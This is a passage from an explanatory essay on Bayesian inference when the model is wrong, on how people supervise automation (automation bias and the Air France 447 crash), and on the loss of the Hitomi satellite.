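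For a single parameter, the width depends on two numbers, both taken at the parameter value closest to the truth. V is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, which measures how sharply the model distinguishes neighbouring values. D is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope from one observation to the next, which measures how much the evidence actually fluctuates. With n observations:

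variance of the posterior = 1/(nV)

actual variance of the estimate = D/(nV²)

When the model is correct, D equals V, so the two variances agree. With several parameters, V and D become matrices and the second formula becomes V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because D is between two copies of V⁻¹.

Suppose the lander hovers at a constant altitude and averages 100 altimeter readings. The model assumes a scatter of 20 metres, but the actual scatter is 40 metres (again, illustrative figures). The posterior's standard deviation is 20/√100 = 2 metres, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 40/√100 = 4 metres, so the 95% interval contains the true altitude only 67% of the time. More readings shrink both standard deviations in proportion, so the coverage stays at 67%. With an actual scatter of 200 metres, the coverage would be about 16%. Wu and Martin (2020), in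 *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, warn that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even when the wrong model is centred on the right quantity, as it is here.

If the actual scatter were 10 metres, the interval would instead be twice as wide as necessary. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that credible sets for models with several layers of parameters may also be too small or too large, depending on the true process.

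An analyst can estimate D and V from the data and report the sandwich variance instead of the posterior variance. In the altimeter example, this means using the observed scatter of the readings. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, gives the sandwich variance as the lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the true model is unknown. A posterior with a smaller variance implies more precision than any such estimator can have.

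The sandwich estimator corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. In O'Hagan's machine example, a corrected interval would still be centred around 0.565, the slope of the closest straight line, although the true rate was 0.65.

Corrections for a wrong prior have a similar limit. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) adjust credible regions to keep their stated coverage whatever process generates the parameters, but the guarantee holds only if the data model is correct. A wrong data model is a more serious problem than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate and the data model's error does not.

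### Comparing predictions with the data

Since the posterior only ranks hypotheses against each other, someone has to compare the winner with the data directly. George Box proposed such a check in 1980, using the predictions a model makes from its prior. Donald Rubin's version of 1984 uses predictions from the posterior, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one with that value.
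3. Compute a chosen statistic T for the simulated dataset, such as the number of heads.
4. Repeat many times and see where the real dataset's T falls among the simulated ones.

In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended this posterior predictive check to measures of misfit that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. The check resembles the residual tests for Kalman filters, but it applies to any model that can simulate data.

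In the coin example, nearly every draw from the posterior is 0.6, so the simulated datasets have about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The observed 520 heads is 5.2 standard deviations below the simulated mean, and a coin with a bias of 0.6 would produce so few heads only about twice in ten million runs. The posterior odds were 11 million to 1 in favour of 0.6, yet the check rejects 0.6 on the same data.

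The result depends on the choice of T. If the analyst had instead counted how often a toss matched the one before it, the check would most likely have passed. A coin with a bias of 0.6 would produce about 520 matches in 1,000 tosses and a fair coin about 500, a gap of only 1.2 standard deviations.

Critics object that these checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the data, so a poor model can look better than it is. If the model allowed any bias from 0 to 1, the posterior would centre near 0.52 and the simulated datasets would have about 520 heads. A check on the number of heads would then pass however many heads the coin gave. In the original example, the model allowed only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, so fitting could do little to pull the predictions towards the data.

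One reply is that the bias is towards caution. A model that fails a check on the same data it was fitted to has failed despite an advantage, so the main drawback is that errors go unnoticed. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists three remedies for analysts who want a more sensitive test. They can run the procedure on simulated datasets to learn how the check behaves when the model is right, remove the information in the test statistic T from the posterior, or test the model on data held back from the fit. The simulations may require hundreds of refits. Holding data back is difficult when observations depend on each other, because the held-back data are then not independent of the data used in the fit.

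Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well such checks work on the kind of statistical programs that language models now write. They built 200 test cases, each with a planted error. In one type, the program used a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, for counts with a much larger variance. Every program ran normally, so ordinary software tests caught none of the errors. Predictive checks combined with other diagnostics, without a correct program for comparison, caught 62% of the errors and raised false alarms on 2% of correct programs. Comparing predictions for held-back data with those of a small library of standard models raised the detection rate to 78%. Detection was weakest for errors that left the data's averages and spread looking about right.

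Another diagnostic, simulation-based calibration, is easy to misread. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, fits the model, and checks whether posterior intervals contain the known parameters as often as they should. This can reveal computational errors, but Xu and colleagues found that it cannot by itself detect a mismatch between the model and real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* describes a horsefly study in which the parameter estimates were well calibrated on simulated data, but trees simulated from the fitted model differed from the inferred trees in the ratio of outer to inner branch lengths. This difference exposed an error in the model of the tree.

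Giving a language model results from the wrong kind of test may make it worse at repairing a program than giving it no test results. Xu and colleagues asked language models to repair programs whose errors were invisible in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of them when told only that the program might be wrong, 25% when told that it had passed its software tests, and 100% when shown the statistical diagnostics. Each figure rests on only about a dozen runs, but pooled comparisons across models differed in the same direction.

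### Weakening the update

If every hypothesis is false, it is hard to say what a posterior probability means. Jewson reviews an answer that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker gave in 2016. On their account, the posterior is a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. Among all possible ways q of weighting the hypotheses, Bayes' rule picks the one that minimises

average over hypotheses, weighted by q, of [−log-likelihood of the data] + KL(q, prior)

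No hypothesis has to be true for this to make sense, and an analyst who knows the model is wrong can change either part of the sum. The simplest change raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

new posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A value below 1 makes each observation count for less, which widens the posterior. With w = 0.1, the odds in the coin example fall from 1.5⁴⁰ to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the posterior for 0.6 falls from practically 100% to about 83%. Getting 52 heads in 100 tosses would give the same posterior at w = 1.

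A fixed w only delays the problem. The typical size of the log odds is proportional to w times the square root of the number of tosses, so with w = 0.1 the posterior takes 100 times as many tosses to become as polarised as it does with w = 1.

Coarsened posteriors, which Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed in 2018, deal with this by letting w shrink as data accumulate. They use the probability that the model would produce data near the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. A common approximation gives w = α/(α + n), where 1/α is roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the analyst expects between the model and the truth. For the coin, that divergence is 0.020, so α is about 50. After 1,000 tosses, w is 0.048 and the posterior for 0.6 is 68%. If the coin is fair, further tosses bring the posterior back towards 50%.

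The drawback is that the posterior stays uncertain even when one of the hypotheses is right, because the data can never carry more weight than α observations, here 50. If the coin's bias really were 0.6, the posterior probability of that hypothesis would level off at about 98%, however many times the coin was tossed. The analyst also has to specify the distance between the model and the truth, which is usually unknown.

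#### Losses that resist extreme observations

Other methods replace the log-likelihood. As the probability a hypothesis gives to an observation approaches zero, the log-likelihood penalises the hypothesis without limit, so a single extreme reading can dominate the result, as the failed sensor's reading did in the Navy's plain average. Huber's loss, from 1964, penalises large residuals in proportion to their size instead of their square. Tukey's loss levels off, so a reading that is extreme enough has no influence.

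Tukey's loss, like a gate, works well for noise spikes, but it would also reject correct readings after the lander crosses the edge of a crater. Robust losses also do not help in the coin example, because no toss is an outlier.

Changing the loss can also change what the system estimates. Jewson points out that several losses would find the correct parameter if the model were right, but when the model is wrong, each can lead to a different "closest" value. Choosing a loss therefore partly means choosing which errors matter. The scale of a loss is arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower, so the analyst still has to choose a learning rate.

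#### Who chooses the learning rate

In the altimeter example, where the model assumes a scatter of 20 metres and the true scatter is 40, the best w is (20/40)² = 0.25. The posterior's standard deviation then doubles to 4 metres, which matches the estimate's actual standard deviation. An analyst who doesn't know the true scatter can find such a value by resampling the data many times and choosing the w at which the intervals have the right coverage. Wu and Martin compare several methods of this type.

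A single w generally can't correct every parameter. Suppose the lander also estimates its speed with a sensor that scatters half as much as the model assumes. The altitude estimate needs w = 0.25 and the speed estimate needs w = 4, so any common value leaves at least one interval with the wrong width. Some methods adjust the shape of the likelihood so that the posterior covariance matches the sandwich covariance for all the parameters.

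SafeBayes, which Peter Grünwald introduced in 2012, uses the data to choose w. For each of several candidate values, it predicts each observation using the posterior formed from the earlier ones, and it keeps the value with the smallest total loss. The analyst still chooses the loss and the candidate values.

All of these data-driven methods assume that the model will be wrong in future in about the same way as it was in the data used to set w. After a distribution shift, a value of w that used to give intervals containing the true value as often as stated may no longer do so. In an automated system, the designer either fixes w in advance or chooses the procedure that sets it.

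### Posteriors designed for prediction

Generalised updating with a fixed w still concentrates on a single hypothesis in most cases, but more slowly. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that this concentration conflicts with how scientists think about uncertainty. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that contradicts some measurements, and more measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in any one setting of the model's parameters.

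Their alternative changes the order of two operations. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores. A predictively oriented posterior first averages the hypotheses' predictions and then scores the combined prediction. In its simplest form, it minimises

−(sum over observations of log[average prediction for that observation]) + KL(q, prior)

If one hypothesis is true, both methods eventually concentrate on it. If none is true, a mixture may predict better than any single hypothesis, in which case the new posterior stays spread out no matter how much data arrives.

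In the coin example, if the weight on the 0.6 hypothesis is q, the combined prediction for heads is 0.4 + 0.2q, which matches the observed share of 0.52 when q is 0.6. The prior pulls q very slightly towards one half, so the predictively oriented posterior gives the 0.6 hypothesis a weight of just under 60%. The table compares the methods on the original data and on a million tosses with 500,500 heads, a typical result for a fair coin.

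| Method | Weight on 0.6 after 520 heads in 1,000 | Predicted share of heads | Weight on 0.6 after 500,500 heads in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | practically 100% | 0.60 | practically 100% |
| Learning rate w = 0.1 | 83% | 0.57 | practically 100% |
| Coarsened, α = 50 | 68% | 0.54 | about 50% |
| Predictively oriented | 60% | 0.52 | about 50% |

The predictively oriented posterior predicts best here and requires no estimate of how wrong the model is. However, its weights no longer give the probability that each hypothesis is the right one. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that it also lacks a simple rule for updating on one observation at a time. This could be a serious obstacle for a navigation computer that takes a measurement every second.

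Liu and colleagues use the disagreement between the two posteriors to detect misspecification. If the model is right, the predictions of both should converge as data accumulate, so a persistent gap suggests that the model is wrong. To decide how large a gap is suspicious, they simulate datasets from the fitted model, so that the model is correct by construction, and measure the gap between the two posteriors for each dataset. In simulated regression problems, the test detected wrong models, and it became more sensitive with more data and less sensitive with more parameters. Changing the balance between the data and the prior by a factor of ten made little difference. They have partial mathematical guarantees for the test's false-alarm rate, so far only for models that are linear in their parameters.

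They also tried the method on seismic tomography, which reconstructs underground structure from the travel times of waves. In a simulated test, the model had to estimate the wave speed in 441 grid cells from 256 travel times produced by 16 sensors. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions but differed clearly when it had wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors but less confident than the other posterior in the centre of the grid, so a wrong model doesn't make every interval too narrow. The full test would have required too much computation, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. This took about twice as much computation as the ordinary analysis. The comparison shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty part.

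The detector works only if mixing hypotheses improves the predictions. Suppose the coin had produced 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. No mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 can predict more than 60% heads, so both posteriors would agree, with practically all their weight on 0.6. A predictive check would still find the problem, since 700 is 6.5 standard deviations above the expected 600. It is therefore better to use both methods.

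### Networks that learn posteriors from simulations

Some models are too complicated for anyone to write down their likelihood, but a computer can still simulate data from them. Researchers increasingly train neural networks to do the inference in such cases. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, describe software for this approach, known as amortised Bayesian inference. It draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and trains a network to produce a posterior for the parameters from the simulated data. Training is slow, but afterwards the network can return a posterior for a new dataset almost instantly. (The method differs from a Bayesian neural network, which holds a posterior over its own weights.)

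A wrong simulator causes two separate errors. First, as Berk described, even a perfectly computed posterior concentrates on the least wrong setting of the simulator. Second, the real data may look unlike anything in the training set, and a network that has learned to approximate the posterior only on simulated data may then produce output that is not the posterior of any model. A conventional sampling algorithm, if it converges, avoids the second error because it still returns the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model.

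If a network were trained on runs of 1,000 tosses from coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6, nearly all its training runs would have between 350 and 650 heads. Given a run with 900 heads, Bayes' rule would produce a posterior concentrated just below 0.6, which is wrong but follows from the assumptions. The network's answer would depend on how it happened to extrapolate, and could be a narrow interval anywhere in its range.

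Simulation-based calibration is quick with these networks because they can process hundreds of simulated datasets in moments, but it still can't detect that the simulator is wrong.

BayesFlow checks the real data for this problem before anyone relies on the posterior. Part of the network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, its summary statistics. The software flags the real dataset if its summary lies too far outside the range of the simulated ones. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between the real summary and the centre of the cloud of simulated summaries, adjusted for the cloud's shape. This measure works best if the simulated summaries are roughly normally distributed, so the designers can add a term to the training objective that pushes them towards a normal distribution.

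This test can only detect differences that survive the compression. If the summary contained only the number of heads, 900 heads in 1,000 tosses would stand out, but 500 heads followed by 500 tails would look ordinary, although a simulated coin would almost never produce that sequence. A network trained to summarize the tosses for estimating the coin's bias gains little by keeping their order. Designers can reduce the risk of missing such differences by adding statistics chosen for checking the simulator, even if those statistics don't help estimate its parameters.

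Kühmichel and colleagues also describe several repairs. Designers can add outliers to some of the simulated training data, which makes the network less sensitive to bad readings but somewhat less accurate on clean data. They can also train the network to be consistent with Bayes' rule. For a given dataset, prior × likelihood ÷ posterior should be the same for every parameter setting, so any variation means the network's output is wrong. Where a likelihood is available, they can correct a flagged posterior by reweighting its samples. Consistency training and reweighting bring the estimated posterior closer to the one Bayes' rule gives for the simulator, but if the simulator is wrong, that posterior still concentrates on the simulator's least wrong parameter setting.

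## People as supervisors of automation, 1983 to 2026

Residual plots, predictive checks and commands to reset a filter help only if someone uses them. That person is often short of time, busy with other work and used to the automation being right. Designers tend to assume that the person will notice when the automation is wrong, as do lawmakers who require human oversight of AI. Research since the 1980s and the loss of an airliner in 2009 give reasons to doubt this.

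### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who automates a job because people are unreliable still leaves human operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These include taking over when something abnormal happens, which is usually the hardest part of the job.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. If the process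 then starts to swing, they have difficulty telling whether the fault or their own handling is the cause.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

Simply watching the machine is also difficult. Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but someone has to notice when an alarm isn't working. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task",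 because if a company installed a computer to make better decisions than people, a person can't judge in real time whether each decision is right.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general ways of working out what is wrong. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have.

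Some of her evidence favored automation. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do, performance was better with an autopilot.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's suggestion as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues coined the term while studying accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight-management systems. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) describes the same problem among people who use AI advice in medical diagnosis, forensic science and credit scoring. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

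The benefit of having a person check a machine's advice depends on whether the person can tell which suggestions are wrong. Accepting the advice about as often as it is right is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 70. If the person accepts the advice in 80 cases chosen at random, 64 of the accepted suggestions will be correct. In the other 20 cases they use their own judgement and get 14 right, for a total of 78, which is worse than the AI alone. If they instead rejected exactly the 20 wrong suggestions and again got 14 of those cases right, the total would be 94.

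Experiments suggest that people find this difficult. In several that Mikhaylova and colleagues review, people reported less confidence in their decisions when the adviser proved unreliable or expressed less certainty, but they followed its suggestions just as often. In another experiment, people's confidence in a decision tended to match the confidence the AI had stated for it. An overconfident model may therefore make its supervisor overconfident too.

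Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce over-reliance, but on its own it also leads them to reject good advice. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

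### Alarms for rare faults

An alarm can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose it detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without a fault, and that the fault is present in 1 case in 10,000. In a million cases, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

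Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that people who over-rely on AI may be showing base-rate neglect, which here would mean forgetting how rare the fault is and mistaking the 99% chance that the system detects a fault for the chance that an alarm is real.

A more sensitive alarm would hardly help, because even if it caught every fault, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of them real. Requiring two independent alarms to sound together would have a similar effect, and requiring three would raise the figure to about 99%. But combining alarms this way works only if they fail independently, and three identical sensors in the same storm may all fail together.

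An operator who investigates every alarm finds about 101 false ones for each real fault. More than a third of operators would find no fault in their first 100 alarms. They therefore learn to treat the alarm as meaningless, and anyone who ignores the next one will almost certainly be right. Checking is still worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about 100 times as bad as making a check, as it surely would be on an aircraft, but operators don't see the consequences of a miss until a real fault occurs.

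The habit is especially dangerous when faults become more common, because the alarm is then more likely to be correct. If 1 case in 10 has the fault, the same alarm is correct 92% of the time.

False alarms are only one reason people ignore warnings. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation authority, reviewed the research in its *Final Report* (2012) on Air France flight 447. Studies had found that people may also miss a warning because it is rare or harsh, or because they are busy with a demanding task. When sights and sounds conflict, people tend to believe what they see.

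### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving one copilot flying and another monitoring. The aircraft calculated its airspeed from air pressure measured by three Pitot probes, small tubes facing into the airflow. Shortly after 2:10 UTC, ice crystals probably blocked all three, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

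The flight computers detected that the speeds disagreed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control followed. The computers also switched to "alternate law", a set of control rules without the usual protection against a stall. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and lose lift.)

The crew's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn off the automatic guidance and hold a known pitch and thrust. In BEA's simulation, even without the flying pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled only gradually to the left and stayed close to its altitude for a while.

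The flying pilot instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and repeatedly asked him to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, and neither pilot called for the procedure.

The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls set full thrust and kept raising the nose. About 15 seconds later, all the displayed speeds were valid again, so the original fault was over. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute. He did not recognise the stall either, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

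#### The stall warning that fell silent

The stall warning stopped just after the captain returned, although by then the angle of attack was more than 40 degrees. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work properly, so the computers treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false alarms. During the stall the measured speeds fell below that limit, and without a valid angle the warning could not sound.

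This rule worked like a Kalman filter's gate, except that it used one measurement to decide whether to discard another. It also made the warning misleading. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning started again. When he raised the nose, it stopped. BEA found that at least twice he seems to have reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose.

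False speeds had probably interfered with the warning earlier as well. The angle at which it sounds depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the iced probes gave very low values, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The warning sounded twice, for about a second or less each time, instead of for several seconds. BEA thinks these brief alarms may have led the crew to doubt the later, continuous one.

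The flying pilot may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had linked the shaking that comes before a stall with excessive speed as well, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, although it loses that protection in alternate law. If the aircraft cannot stall, any stall warning must be false, so this belief has the same effect as the lander's zero prior for a map error.

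#### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person misunderstands what a machine is doing because they think it is in a different mode from the one it is in. The person's model of the machine is wrong, even though the machine may be working as designed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem among airline pilots in the 1990s.

The A330's flight director displays crossbars that show the pilot whether to raise or lower the nose. Before the probes iced over, it was set to hold the cruising altitude. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the bars disappeared, but the flight director stayed on and the bars could return once two readings agreed. At 2:10:26 they returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The target was 1,400 feet per minute from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, a period that covered most of the continuous stall warning.

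The mode indicator on the pilots' displays showed the change, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at the cruising altitude. The bars' earlier disappearance may have made them more convincing, because guidance that disappears when its data are bad seems trustworthy when it returns. If BEA is right, he accepted wrong guidance from the flight director in the same minute that he rejected a correct stall warning.

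### What failed on flight 447

The speed probes were the only equipment that clearly failed. The computers detected within seconds that the speed readings disagreed, and stopped flying the aircraft on false speeds. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the pilots throughout.

The crew raised the nose when they should have held it steady, did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never identified the stall. The two copilots also did not clearly tell each other what they were trying to do, and the monitoring pilot went back to diagnosing the fault before the climb had stopped.

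Several design choices made these errors more likely. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The flight director's bars returned without any action by the crew, the stall warning stopped below 60 knots, and no instrument showed the pilots their angle of attack.

The safety plan also assumed skills that the copilots had little chance to learn. Neither had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure in flight at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises in a simulator at low altitude, and had expected the warning. The autopilot did nearly all the flying at cruising altitude and then handed over in an emergency, which is close to what Bainbridge had described.

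French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty verdict* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. BEA, which does not assign blame, includes the pilots' actions among the causes. Its finding is compatible with holding the companies responsible if they should have expected crews to make such errors.

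### Are people a sound last check?

Earlier flights give some support to this view. The BEA studied 13 cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, but the aircraft always stayed within safe limits and the crew later regained the use of it. In a separate case in 2003, the pilots of a TAM A330 raised the nose to 13 degrees after losing their airspeed. When the stall warnings sounded, they pushed the nose firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

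However, BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure, and four had not identified the problem. Two crews switched the autopilot back on when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Since an A330 or A340 in steady cruise needs little correction, the 13 crews may have succeeded partly because they mostly left the controls alone.

Other crews also distrusted the stall warning. It sounded in nine of the 13 cases, usually because turbulence had briefly increased the angle of attack, and the danger generally passed without drastic action. Many crews in 17 similar events, two of them among the 13, reported that they had thought the warning inconsistent with the situation. BEA concluded that other crews on flight 447 might well have ignored the first brief warnings too.

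Airbus, Air France and the aviation authorities knew that probes could ice over, and Airbus and Air France had begun to replace the type involved. The first aircraft received its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. But the companies and authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. These good outcomes kept them from noticing that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

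On this evidence, people are a useful last check when they have time to think, recent practice and information that doesn't depend on the faulty source. Bainbridge called people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and less effective when they are. The monitoring pilot on flight 447 worked out from his instruments that the aircraft was climbing, and BEA judged that his imprecise instructions to descend would have been enough in the short term. But the crew had less than a minute before the stall warning and no practice at that altitude. Counting on a person to catch rare faults at short notice is therefore unsafe unless tests with realistic surprises show that people can do it. BEA recommended regular training in high-altitude stalls and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have let the pilots check the stall warning directly.

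## Spacecraft and aircraft that believed the wrong source, 2016 to 2023

On flight 447, the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and left the problem to the crew. An uncrewed spacecraft is often out of contact or too far away for anyone to step in, so its designers must decide before launch what the software will do when a measurement and an estimate disagree. Three spacecraft crashed or broke up between 2016 and 2023 after their software handled such a disagreement badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 because their software made the opposite error and acted on a false reading without comparing it with anything else.

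### Hitomi, 2016

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure. The satellite was out of contact when the trouble began, so JAXA inferred part of the sequence of events from later data and checked it with simulations. All times are in Japan Standard Time.

Hitomi's software used gyroscopes and a star tracker to calculate which way the satellite was pointing. The gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up these rates to get the direction. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, called a bias, which makes the calculated direction less accurate over time. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second, for example, causes an error of 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. A star tracker, a camera that finds the direction from the positions of the stars, doesn't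 build up errors this way but gives fewer readings. A Kalman filter compared the two, estimated the gyroscopes' bias and subtracted it.

At about 03:22 the satellite finished turning towards a new target, with the Earth blocking the star tracker's view. The tracker resumed readings at about 04:10, and the software reset the filter. The designers had chosen a high gain for the period after a reset so that the bias estimate would settle quickly and astronomers would lose little observing time. But the high gain also meant that the first few readings could push the estimate far from the true value. This had happened after earlier manoeuvres too, but further readings had soon corrected it.

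This time the tracker dropped out almost immediately, probably because too few stars in its view were bright enough for its default settings. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, although the real bias was only about 0.3. The satellite was not turning, but the software subtracted the false bias and calculated a rotation of about 21.7 degrees per hour in the opposite direction. It used the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the satellite, to stop this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite turning. The gyroscopes measured the real rotation correctly, but the software subtracted it as bias and calculated that the satellite was almost stationary.

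By about 04:14 the tracker was working again and measuring the true direction, but the software discarded any tracker reading more than 1 degree from its own estimate. The error in that estimate was growing at 21.7 degrees per hour, so it passed 1 degree after 2.8 minutes. After four minutes it was about 1.4 degrees, and the software discarded the correct readings. If the tracker had recovered a little over a minute sooner, the software would have accepted its readings, and the filter would probably have corrected the bias. Instead, the error reached about 36 degrees by 05:49.

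JAXA explains the 1-degree rule by saying that star trackers sometimes produce noisy readings, while the estimate from the gyroscopes is fairly accurate even without the tracker, and that the designers expected staff on the ground to deal with unusual cases. But that estimate was accurate only if the bias estimate was right. Even uncorrected, the ordinary bias of 0.3 degrees per hour would have taken more than three hours to cause an error of 1 degree, so a gap that large would normally have pointed to a fault in the tracker. With the false bias estimate, the error reached 1 degree in less than three minutes. The disagreement also lasted for hours, which occasional noise in the tracker could not explain.

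#### The evidence that nobody used

Hitomi carried a sun sensor that could have shown that the satellite's solar panels were turning away from the Sun. But the sensor was accurate only over a 20-degree range, and normal observations could put the panels up to 30 degrees from the Sun. The designers were concerned that using the sensor would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations, so they had the software calculate the Sun's direction from its estimate of the satellite's attitude (the direction it was pointing). The calculated direction contained the same error as the estimate, so checking it could not reveal the error. By the last ground contact, the panels were facing about 123 degrees away from the Sun.

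The satellite also had a second star tracker, but it was not in use because JAXA had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings. It might not have helped even in normal service, because the satellite would have been set to ignore both trackers whenever either was unavailable. This setting was meant to keep the satellite's pointing steady during observations.

Hitomi broke up at about 10:37, about six and a half hours after the tracker's dropout. In between, it made contact with ground stations at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, for 12 or 13 minutes each time. Its data showed an abnormal attitude at all three contacts and low power at the first and last. But JAXA was using the contacts only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the data. The satellite could also report how many tracker updates in a row the filter had skipped. The designers chose not to automate a response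 to this count because they expected ground staff to handle it, but they had not made clear what the staff should do.

#### A fallback with the wrong settings

At 21.7 degrees per hour, a full turn takes more than 16 hours, so the rotation was too slow to damage the satellite, but the reaction wheels were accumulating momentum. Electromagnets normally remove this momentum by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they did not work properly because the attitude estimate was wrong. At the last contact, the wheels had reached 112 of their permitted 120 units of momentum. Soon afterwards they passed the limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to control the satellite and the sun sensor to find the Sun.

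This fallback did not depend on the false attitude estimate, but its thruster settings were wrong. About four weeks earlier, an employee of a support company had copied numbers between two software tools without knowing that negative values had to be made positive. Nobody tested the new settings in the simulator before an operator sent them to the satellite. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until both solar panels and a long boom carrying some of the instruments broke off. JAXA estimates that the boom would have broken at 90 to 125 degrees per second and the panels at about 150.

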